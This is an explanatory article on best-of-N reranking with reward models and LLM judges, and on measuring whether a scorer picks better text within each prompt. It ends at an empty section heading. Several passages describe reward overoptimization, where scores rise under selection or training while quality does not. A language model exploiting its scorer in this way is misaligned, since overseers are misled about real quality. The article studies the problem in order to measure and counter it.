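# Testing whether a learned reranker picks better language-model text

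## What is a learned reranker, and what does using one assume?

A learned reranker is a trained model that scores several candidate texts for one prompt so that a system can keep the highest-scoring one. The candidates usually come from a language model, which picks each word partly at random, so repeated runs on one prompt give different texts, some better than others. Developers use rerankers to get better answers from a model without retraining it, and to choose training texts for later models.

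Suppose a prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The language model writes four, and the reranker gives each a score:

| Candidate | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Air scatters blue sunlight much more than red, so blue light reaches us from every part of the sky. | 1.3 |
| B | The sky is blue because of a remarkable effect known as Rayleigh scattering. | 2.1 |
| C | Sunlight holds many colours, and air does not affect them all alike. | 0.8 |
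| D | The sky looks blue because of how sunlight meets the air. | −0.4 |

The system returns B. This procedure is best-of-N sampling, here with N = 4, and the four texts are the candidate pool. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for getting text out of language models, define it as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} v(x, y_n), \qquad y_n \sim g(\cdot \mid x),$$

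where $x$ is the prompt, $g$ the process that generates candidates and $v$ the scoring function. The cost grows roughly in proportion to N. The method needs no access to the inner workings of the generator, so it also works with a model that a company offers only as an online service.

Many readers would say that A explains the colour of the sky and B only names the explanation. If they are right, the scorer has made a mistake, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

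### Kinds of scorer

The most common scorer is a reward model, which learns from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it on the marked pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, sets out the usual training rule, which comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one, the probability of that preference is

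$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the model to make the loss over all $n$ pairs as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the sum. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the pair adds 2.13.

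This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about the sky, while leaving other prompts' scores alone, would not change the loss. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training doesn't justify comparing it with the score of an answer to a different prompt, which is why later sections look at within-prompt correlation. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling all four scores in the table would still return B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that optimising responses requires the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order.

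Contrastive rankers learn to order a whole list of candidates. *PairReranker* (Jiang, Lin and Ren, 2022) describes one for text summaries, SimCLS (Liu and Liu, 2021). An encoder turns the source document and each candidate summary into vectors (lists of numbers), and a candidate's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the document's. For training, an automatic metric sorts the candidates by how closely they match a human-written summary. The loss penalises the model whenever a better candidate fails to outscore a worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between them in the sorted list.

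Both of these scorers are pointwise, meaning they score each candidate separately. Jiang and colleagues thought this was a weakness because candidates from one model closely resemble each other, and scoring them one at a time may miss small differences. Their pairwise reranker takes the source and two candidates as a single input and estimates which candidate is better. They trained it using only the best and worst candidates for each source.

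Pairwise comparison has drawbacks of its own. A pool of 15 candidates contains 105 pairs, so Jiang and colleagues instead made a single pass of 14 comparisons, in which the current winner meets the next candidate. The verdict can also depend on which candidate comes first in the input, so they shuffled the order during training and ran each comparison in both orders when choosing. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner of a single pass depends on where the pass began. In their tests on news summaries, the advantage over pointwise scoring was small. With candidates from the summarising model PEGASUS, the pairwise reranker scored 47.29 on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, and the best pointwise reranker scored 47.16. With candidates from GPT-3, the scores were 40.41 and 39.62.

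An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. It needs no training for the task, and it can work pointwise, pairwise or on the whole pool at once. For example, *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose the best of three attempts by a software agent. The judge's input depends on the task. It receives the question and three final answers for search questions, the three finished code changes for some programming tasks, and the complete record of each attempt for others.

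Verifiers estimate whether an answer is correct, typically as a probability between 0 and 1, so they suit mathematics and programming better than prose. Some now write out their reasoning first. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a verifier for agents that act in a physical or simulated setting writes a chain of reasoning and then answers yes or no. The score for each candidate action is the average of several such verdicts. Averaging makes the score steadier, but it is still coarse. With four verdicts, a candidate can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so candidates can easily tie. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model that predicts the outcome of software tests without running them and uses that prediction to choose among code changes. Its precision was 71.64%, so more than a quarter of the attempts it marked as successes were failures.

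Some reranking methods don't use a trained scorer. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Deoras and colleagues, 2023) picks the candidate that shares the most words with the others in its pool, on the theory that what many samples have in common is likely to be right. Such methods are useful baselines for a learned reranker because they take almost no compute.

### From translation lists to current models

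Reranking is older than large language models. It began in parsing and speech recognition, where a fast search produced a list of likely analyses, called the n-best list, and a second model reordered it. By 2004 it was also being used in machine translation. That year, in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och, Gildea and colleagues took an existing system's 1,000 best candidate translations of each Chinese sentence and reranked them with a weighted sum of features, many of them grammatical. This raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 31.6 to 32.9. They calculated that a perfect reranker could have scored 45.3 with the same lists.

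Much of the gap between 32.9 and 45.3 is an artefact, because the perfect choice was made using the same references that then graded it. When Och and colleagues chose with one reference and graded with the other three, the gain from perfect selection shrank from 11.7 points to 3.4. A single reference is a poor guide to the best translation, so the true room for improvement was probably between those two figures. The same caution applies to any "best possible" figure obtained by picking and grading with the same labels.

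In work on language models, the scorer is now often a language model itself. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic tested its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software problems by running several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke visible tests, and letting an internal scoring model choose among the rest. The model solved 82% of the problems this way and 77.2% in single runs. Both the tests and the scorer contributed to the 4.8-point difference, and the two figures do not show how much the scorer added.

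Rerankers also filter training data. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), preference pairs are most commonly built by sampling several responses from one model and having a person, a reward model or a judge identify the better and worse ones. If the scorer makes an error, the next model learns from it. Stronger selection does not always make better training data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared pairs made from the best and worst of six completions, as scored by a reward model, with pairs made from two random completions. In several cases, a standard method of preference training did better on the random pairs. The scores may have been bad, or extreme pairs may be less useful for training even when the scores are good.

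### What the choice takes for granted

Best-of-N improves on a random pick only if the candidates differ in quality, the scorer orders candidates for the same prompt correctly, and that order holds at the top, where the choice is made. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) similarly noted that ranks have meaning only among translations of the same source sentence, that only the quality of the top-scoring translation matters, and that ranks become unreliable when the candidates are hard to tell apart.

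In the sky example, suppose the true quality of the four sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.90 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.69 for C and 0.68 for D. Perfect selection gives 0.90. A scorer that ties all four is equivalent to a random pick, which gives 0.74 on average. Reranking this pool can therefore improve on a random pick by at most 0.16, and all of that gain comes from picking A.

If A's quality had been 0.71, perfect selection would have gained less than 0.02 over random choice, and no scorer could have done better. A reranker can therefore help only when the candidates in a pool differ in quality. Jain and colleagues report that some samples for the same input are substantially better than the average one, and the lists that Jiang and colleagues examined show the same for older summarising models. But the spread depends on the generator, the prompt and the sampling settings, so a finding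 about one generator may not hold for another.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that, for a fixed prompt, gives higher values to preferable responses. This is a reasonable starting point for a mathematical argument, but a trained model orders responses to the same prompt correctly only to some degree, and it takes experiments to measure that degree.

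The scores in the first table show why order at the top needs separate attention. The scorer ranked the candidates B, A, C, D. It got five of the six possible pairs right, an accuracy of 83%, but returned a sentence of quality 0.70, which is worse than the random average. Another scorer might rank them A, D, C, B. It would get only three of the six pairs right, the same accuracy as guessing, but would return the best sentence. Pair accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but best-of-N is affected only by mistakes that change which candidate ranks first, in proportion to the quality lost.

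In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) studied this failure on questions with definite answers. Best-of-N often came close to perfect accuracy with perfect rewards, but accuracy fell drastically with the imperfect scores of real reward models. Even then, when they repeated the selection on resampled pools, the correct answer was often the most frequent result. Returning that result beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 set-ups, so the scores evidently held useful information that picking the single highest score did not reliably use. The method depends on counting identical answers, so it can't be applied directly to essays that all differ.

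### Why training on human preferences is not enough

Even a reward model trained on many thousands of human choices needs further checking, because reranking applies it to texts unlike those it was trained on.

Part of the difference lies in where the texts come from. A reranker may be trained on other models' output, or on pairs that match a strong model's answer with a weak one's, and then have to choose among similar answers from a single strong model. Jiang and colleagues met a version of this problem in summarisation. A model writes better summaries of documents from its own training data than of new ones, and rerankers trained on those better summaries did badly on ordinary ones. The researchers had to train two generators, each on half of the data, and collect candidates from each only for the half it had not seen. A plainer example comes from the translation researchers of 2004, who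 tried scoring sentences by the probability that a grammatical parser assigns to them. The scores were higher on average for the system's faulty output than for human translations, probably because the system used fewer rare words.

Selection also matters because every score is partly quality and partly error, so keeping the highest score favours candidates that the scorer overrates. This is why B won in the example. On average, a reranker therefore overrates the texts it returns, even if its errors cancel out over the whole pool. With a larger pool, the effect can grow into overoptimization, where scores keep rising but quality does not. Ordinary preference data contain few of these overrated texts, because nobody chose the texts for their high scores.

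A related problem arises when developers train a language model against a reward model, because training changes the texts the language model produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original model's texts gives statistically inconsistent estimates for the new ones, meaning that more data from the original model would not correct them. Refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on training texts that resemble the new output, improved results in summarisation and chat. Best-of-N does not change the generator, but it also shifts the output towards texts with high scores.

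*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to look for outputs that get unusually high reward but have little independent support, and to measure improvement with tests other than the reward model used in training. For a reranker, this means collecting new quality labels on the pools of candidate texts it will rank in use, including the texts it picks.

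## Why can a scorer agree with the labels overall and still pick the wrong text?

A developer can check a reranker by collecting quality labels for many candidates and computing the correlation between all the scores and all the labels. This correlation can be high even if the reranker picks the worse text for every prompt, because it mixes agreement about which prompts got good answers with agreement about which answer to a given prompt is better. Best-of-N depends only on agreement about answers to the same prompt.

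Suppose two prompts, A and B, have two candidates each:

| Candidate | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The correlation between quality and score is 0.95, but the reranker returns A2 and B2, the worse answer each time. The correlation is high because the scorer correctly ranks both answers to A above both answers to B. That ranking doesn't help the reranker, which never has to choose between an answer to A and an answer to B.

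### Prompt averages and deviations

Write $S_{xi}$ for the score of candidate $i$ for prompt $x$, and $Q_{xi}$ for its quality. Each is the average for that prompt plus the candidate's deviation from the average:

$$S_{xi} = \bar S_x + s_{xi}, \qquad Q_{xi} = \bar Q_x + q_{xi}.$$

All candidates for a prompt share $\bar S_x$, so the reranker picks the one with the highest $s_{xi}$. They also share $\bar Q_x$, which is what a random pick gives on average. The gain over a random pick is therefore the $q_{xi}$ of the chosen text, and the prompt averages affect neither the choice nor the gain.

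They do affect the overall correlation. Let $b_S$ be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and $b_Q$ the same share for quality. If every prompt has the same number of candidates,

$$r_{\text{overall}} = \sqrt{b_S\, b_Q}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_Q)}\; r_{\text{within}},$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages and $r_{\text{within}}$, the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation of the deviations. In the example, 97.3% of the variance in both columns lies between prompts. The averages agree perfectly and the deviations are exactly opposed, so the overall correlation is 0.973 × 1 + 0.027 × (−1), or 0.95.

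This can easily happen with real data. A language model answers some prompts well on every attempt and others badly on every attempt, and even a crude scorer can often separate the two groups. A prompt's topic or the usual length of its answers can also raise or lower scores and labels together without helping to choose between candidates for the same prompt.

Prompt averages can also make a good scorer look bad. The usual way of training a reward model leaves its average score for each prompt arbitrary. If the scores in the table were −1 and −2 for prompt A, and 2 and 1 for prompt B, the reranker would pick the better text both times, but the overall correlation with the labels would be −0.88.

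Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long had to choose between the two calculations. *Ties Matter* (2023) calls them "no-grouping", which pools all translations, and "group-by-item", which computes a correlation among the translations of each source sentence and then averages those correlations. The Workshop on Machine Translation, which runs a regular competition between automatic quality metrics, historically grouped by sentence, then pooled everything in 2021 and reported both in 2022. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still uses both categories.

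For metrics of a few years ago, *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that correlation with human judgements was lower among translations of the same sentence than overall, dropping to a low or fair level. The paper attributes this to most metrics being trained to predict the quality of one translation at a time, which does little to teach them to distinguish between competing translations. BLEU, which measures word overlap, was an exception and did better within sentences than overall.

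The 2024 competition also included "sentinel" metrics, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) used to test ways of calculating agreement. One sentinel scores a translation from the source text alone. It must give every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't choose between them. Any overall correlation it has comes from predicting which sentences translate well.

### Recovery, top-1 accuracy and tie rate

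Recovery measures how much of the available gain the reranker achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{reranker}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $V$ is the average quality, over all prompts, of the texts that the reranker, a random pick or a perfect pick would return. Recovery is 0% for a reranker that only matches a random pick and 100% for a perfect one. In the two-prompt example, the reranker averages 0.50, a random pick 0.55 and a perfect pick 0.60, so recovery is −100%. In the earlier example about the colour of the sky, it is about −27%. The averaging must come before the division because a pool whose candidates barely differ would otherwise produce a huge or undefined ratio.

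Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reranker picks the candidate with the best reference label. Picking at random scores 1/N on average when each pool has N candidates and a single best one. Top-1 accuracy gives no more credit for a candidate slightly worse than the best than for one that is much worse. If a pool's four candidates have qualities 0.90, 0.89, 0.20 and 0.20 and the reranker picks the one at 0.89, its top-1 accuracy on that pool is zero but its recovery is 97%.

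The tie rate is the share of candidate pairs from the same prompt in which both candidates get the same score. When the highest-scoring candidates tie, the reranker has to pick one at random or by an arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever came first.

### How much gain a given correlation buys

A simple model connects the within-prompt correlation to the gain. Assume that within each prompt, score and quality are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and the relation between them is a straight line plus noise). Let their correlation be $\rho$ and let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation of quality. Convert each score to standard units by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and call the result $z$. The expected quality deviation of a candidate with standardised score $z$ is then

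$$E[q \mid z] = \rho\,\sigma_Q\, z.$$

The reranker picks the candidate with the highest $z$ in the pool. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected gain over a random pick is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma_Q\, m_N, \qquad m_4 = 1.03,\quad m_{16} = 1.77,\quad m_{64} = 2.34.$$

A perfect scorer has $\rho = 1$ and gains $\sigma_Q m_N$. Dividing the scorer's gain by the perfect scorer's gain leaves $\rho$. In this model, recovery therefore equals the within-prompt correlation for any pool size, and the overall correlation does not appear in the formula.

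Suppose quality is measured from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10 within prompts, and a scorer has a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with quality. With four candidates, the scorer's pick would be 0.028 better than a random one, while perfect selection would gain 0.103. With 64 candidates, sixteen times as many, the scorer's gain would be 0.063, a little more than twice as large.

The formula depends on the assumptions that scores never tie and that a higher score predicts higher quality at the same rate everywhere, including among the extreme scores that a large pool produces. Real scorers can break both assumptions, so the formula is a baseline to compare measured results against.

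### A test on 5,000 prompts

In a March 2026 preprint, Landesberg measured all of these quantities on one dataset. The dataset has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and four fairly similar candidates for each prompt. An LLM judge rated each candidate separately on a scale from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values.

| Measure | Result |
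|---|---|
| Overall correlation with the labels | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy (25% by chance) | 31.6% |
| Tie rate | 67% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. In the formula for the overall correlation, these figures split the 0.47 into about 0.41 from agreement on prompt averages and about 0.06 from agreement on which candidate was better. With the same agreement on prompt averages, a judge that ranked each prompt's candidates at random would still have reached about 0.41, and one whose deviations from those averages matched the labels perfectly would have reached only 0.63.

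The top-1 accuracy is about 9% of the way from chance to perfect, much less than the 21% recovery. The judge was evidently better at avoiding poor candidates than at finding the best one, and tied scores may explain why. On a subset of 500 prompts, the two highest scores were equal 99% of the time. Nearly every choice there was a random pick among the candidates tied for the top score, so the gain had to come from ruling out lower-scoring ones.

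The reference labels come from an earlier project, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes in detail. GPT-5 gave each response one quality score, and the researchers did not repeat the scoring to see how much it varied. The study therefore measures how well one model predicts another's ratings, and random error in those ratings would itself lower the correlations.

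The judge was probably GPT-4.1-nano, a small model about 16 times cheaper to run than GPT-5, although the March preprint calls its judge GPT-5 in one place. The earlier project used GPT-4.1-nano, and *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), an independent reanalysis of a public sample of the data, reports that the repository names GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the labels. The March preprint also tested GPT-4.1-nano separately against labels from the later GPT-5.2 and found an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, both very close to the main result. The 21% recovery is therefore probably a result for a cheap judge and is weak evidence about the best judges available.

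Ties arise in Sood's sample because the judge gave 61% of 480 labelled responses a score of exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg attributes part of the lost recovery to the coarse scale, but a simulation in the same preprint suggests that having only 20 values is a small part of the problem. With the same underlying noise, recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 values and 40.8% with five. A judge that gives most answers the same score loses far more recovery than one that spreads its scores over all 20 values.

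### Easy comparisons flatter the judge

The earlier project had a fifth source of answers, a model instructed to be unhelpful and confusing. When Landesberg added these answers to the comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of pairs that the judge and the labels put in the same order rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. The judge got 98.2% of the new, easy pairs right but was no better at separating the four similar candidates. Adding more easy pairs raised the overall correlation to as high as 0.89.

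Recovery also rose, from 21.0% to 67.2%. So recovery, like correlation, can be misleading if the test pools contain bad texts that the generator would rarely produce in use.

Sood's analysis shows the same pattern on a small scale. Among 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judge tied 23 and ordered 84.6% of the other 26 correctly. Sood takes this as support for treating LLM judges mainly as comparators. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the remaining eight right, no better than chance. Where both answers came from the same model with the same instructions, it tied 12 of 14 pairs and got the other two wrong. These samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the large study.

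Sood also reports 73.6% agreement over a much larger set of 111,400 pairs, excluding those the judge tied. That figure has little bearing on reranking because the pairs all come from one system's answers to different prompts, which a reranker never needs to compare.

### Five judges compared

Landesberg also gave five judges a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
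|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation. Both measures put the judges in nearly the same order, so overall correlation was somewhat useful for choosing among these five, but it was a poor guide to how much each one would gain. Recovery stayed within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for all five, as the normal model predicts.

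GPT-5.2 was far ahead, but if GPT-5 labeled this sample too, part of the lead may reflect similar preferences in two models from the same company. All five judges are older than the leading models of late 2026.

From the main data, Landesberg derived rough thresholds for best-of-4. Recovering 25% of the possible gain requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17, 50% requires 0.42, 75% requires 0.76 and 90% requires 0.92. Landesberg calls 0.25 weak and suggests that reranking becomes practically useful at around 0.4. The thresholds don't fit the main judge exactly: its correlation of 0.27 should have recovered more than 25%, but it recovered 21%. Whether reranking is useful also depends on how much the candidates differ, since recovering half of a very small possible gain may not justify generating four texts.

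Correlation and recovery are less closely related on other data. With candidates from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, recovery was 86.7% at a within-prompt correlation of 0.63. With pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers, recovery was only 49.5% at a correlation of 0.62. The distribution of quality can vary greatly between candidate pools, and the normal model covers only one such distribution.

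### Other kinds of candidates

Because the main result rests on GPT-5's opinions, Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in these labels lay between problems, so prompt averages could inflate the overall correlation less. The overall correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within problems. The gap between the two was narrower than in the main result, as the formula implies, but the judge still recovered only about 30% of the possible gain on questions whose answers don't depend on taste.

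Another objection is that a reranker normally chooses among several attempts by one generator, whereas the earlier project's candidates came from four similar sources. The sources were Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions, the same model run again with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The resulting pools are close to ordinary best-of-N pools, but they may contain systematic differences that repeated attempts by one model would lack.

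In a pilot, Llama 3.3 70B generated all four candidates for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the labels overall, but only 0.29 within prompts. The judge gave tied scores to 69.4% of pairs, its top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was just 2.2%.

That result is worrying for the most common use of reranking, but the pilot had only 24 prompts. In the main study, 5,000 prompts gave a 95% confidence interval for recovery of 18.8% to 23.2%, or about 2 points either way. If results vary as much from prompt to prompt in the pilot, the interval for 24 prompts would be about 32 points either way. A recovery of 2.2% is therefore compatible with a useless reranker and with one as good as the main judge. The study includes no larger test on candidates from a single generator, and it is a preprint by one author.

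### Why recalibration cannot repair the order

If a judge's scores are too high, a developer can fit a curve that converts each score into a predicted label. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. This can make the scores much more accurate as estimates of quality, but it can't help a reranker choose better texts by correcting their order.

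Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and converting them with a curve that always rises leaves that order unchanged, including any ties. If the curve has flat stretches but never falls, it can create new ties but can't put a lower-scoring candidate ahead.

Fitting such a curve to the four texts at the start of this section gives both answers to A a score of 0.85 and both answers to B a score of 0.25. The overall correlation rises from 0.95 to 0.99. Because the two answers to each question now have the same score, the reranker picks between them at random instead of always picking the worse one.

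Landesberg's results with the five judges are consistent with this reasoning. Isotonic calibration raised the overall correlation by an average of 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A calibration that also used response length could change the order of the candidates, because their lengths differ. It raised the overall correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but reduced the share of pairs in the right order by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, which helped recovery somewhat, but it predicted poorly which text was better.

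Calibration is still useful for comparing whole systems. In the tests by Landesberg and Narayan, raw judge scores put pairs of systems in the right order 90.9% of the time, and calibration with response length raised this to 94.4%. The judge's errors on individual answers largely cancel because each system's result is an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts. A reranker doesn't benefit from this averaging because it makes a separate decision for each prompt.

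### Getting more information from the judge

Improving the order requires new information about the candidates. The judge itself can provide some if it has a preference that a single rounded score conceals. Landesberg had the judge score each candidate five times and averaged the results. On 500 prompts, this cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so most of the ties did not conceal a reliable preference. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, achieved 87% of that improvement with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20. Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring did not help. In a test on 300 prompts, accuracy fell from 39% to 35%.

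A developer could also send doubtful cases to a stronger judge. Asking the original judge for a range around each score found these cases better than looking for a small gap between its top two scores. The gap was almost always zero, so it carried almost no information. With enough budget to send a quarter of the prompts to the stronger judge, choosing those with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible improvement over a random choice of prompts, compared with 5% when choosing by the gap.

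Pairwise judging is the more direct remedy, since it asks which of two texts is better and so discourages ties. Landesberg's tests of it gave conflicting results:

| Test | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, matched pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-4, all six comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best-of-4, all six comparisons, GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In best-of-2, comparing the two candidates directly nearly tripled recovery. In the strict best-of-4 test, where the judge compared every pair of candidates, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. Landesberg concludes that forcing a comparison helps only when the judge's comparisons are accurate enough for the task.

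A best-of-2 choice takes one pairwise verdict, but a best-of-4 choice combines six, some of which may contradict each other. The strict test was also small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. If results varied as much as in the main study, each recovery figure from 100 prompts would be uncertain by roughly 16 points either way, which is more than the difference between the two methods. Using the same prompts for both methods should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the result is weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse.

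An incomplete best-of-4 analysis on the main data suggested the opposite, with pairwise verdicts recovering 51.3% and pointwise scores 20.7%. However, only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six comparisons, and a quarter had none. The large gain in best-of-2 has therefore not been firmly confirmed for bigger pools.

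## Does a high benchmark score mean a scorer will pick better text?

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and candidate answers in which the best answer to each prompt is already known. A scorer's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives that answer the highest score. A benchmark can take only minutes to run, and public leaderboards list results for many scorers, so a developer looking for a reranker may well start there. A high score is some evidence that a scorer will pick better text, but it does not show how much better, or whether the gain will appear on the developer's own prompts.

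### How the benchmarks work

The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench, released in 2024. Each prompt has one chosen answer and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. High accuracy may mean only that the pairs are easy, as with the unhelpful answers in Landesberg's data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by putting one correct answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, which use a different scoring rule. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

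The researchers deliberately created many of the wrong answers. For the factual questions, they told some models to insert subtle errors, and for the on-topic questions, they had a model answer a slightly different question. Reward models were worse at spotting natural factual errors than planted ones. The top reward model on the leaderboard picked the right answer for 98.4% of the on-topic questions, but only 66.3% of those with precise instructions.

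If a pool has one right answer and three equally wrong ones, top-1 accuracy $a$ converts directly into recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The same reward model's accuracy of 84.6% on factual questions therefore corresponds to a recovery of 79%. In pools from a real generator, all four answers may be right or all four wrong, which may partly explain why Landesberg found much higher recovery on RewardBench 2 candidates than on ordinary pools.

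Two other benchmarks from 2024 also go beyond pairs. In RMB, an LLM judge picks the winning answer from a list, and the scorer has to rank it above all the others. One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and the other uses right and wrong answers to existing tests of science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following.

Accuracy on pairs can be a poor guide to accuracy on lists, which is more relevant to a reranker. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for psychological counselling, used both formats. Its best reward model got 86% of pairs right, but ranked the right answer above all four alternatives only 67% of the time. Some drop is inevitable, because the right answer has to win four comparisons instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, it would win all four only 56% of the time. More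 importantly, the format can change which scorer looks better. GPT-4o-mini beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on pairs, by 83.7% to 78.0%, but lost to it on lists, by 62.7% to 73.4%.

### A strong correlation and a "weak" one

Malik and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models with higher benchmark scores pick better answers. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores and the average test results of their picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

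*RewardEval*, listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the same work as *RewardBench 2* under another title, since their abstracts differ only in the benchmark's name. It therefore adds no independent evidence for this finding.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect scorers, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the scorer's accuracy on answers from RewardBench and the gain from using that scorer. They divided this gain by the gain from using the gold standard, so for best-of-N their measure is the same as recovery.

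They also used the scorers for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and the resulting gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO.

Wen and colleagues call their correlation of 0.75 weak, but it is not weak by most standards, and it is not far below the other study's 0.87. The two studies differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves. Wen and colleagues mainly warn that scorers with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different gains. A correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation in gains unexplained.

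An important limitation is that the scorers and the gold standard shared a base model and most of their training labels. A real reward model can differ from human readers in many other ways, so the correlation could be higher or lower if human judgements were the standard.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also report that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of language models optimized against a reward model. They looked for benchmark designs that better predict overoptimization, and make three recommendations:

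- The chosen and rejected answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness.
- Each test should make several comparisons across a wide range of good and bad answers.
- The answers should come from many different models.

The first fits the finding that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. But Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark designs that correlated extremely strongly with overoptimization predicted some kinds of downstream performance less well. They therefore advise treating overoptimization as a useful tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

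### Bad scorers make a benchmark look better

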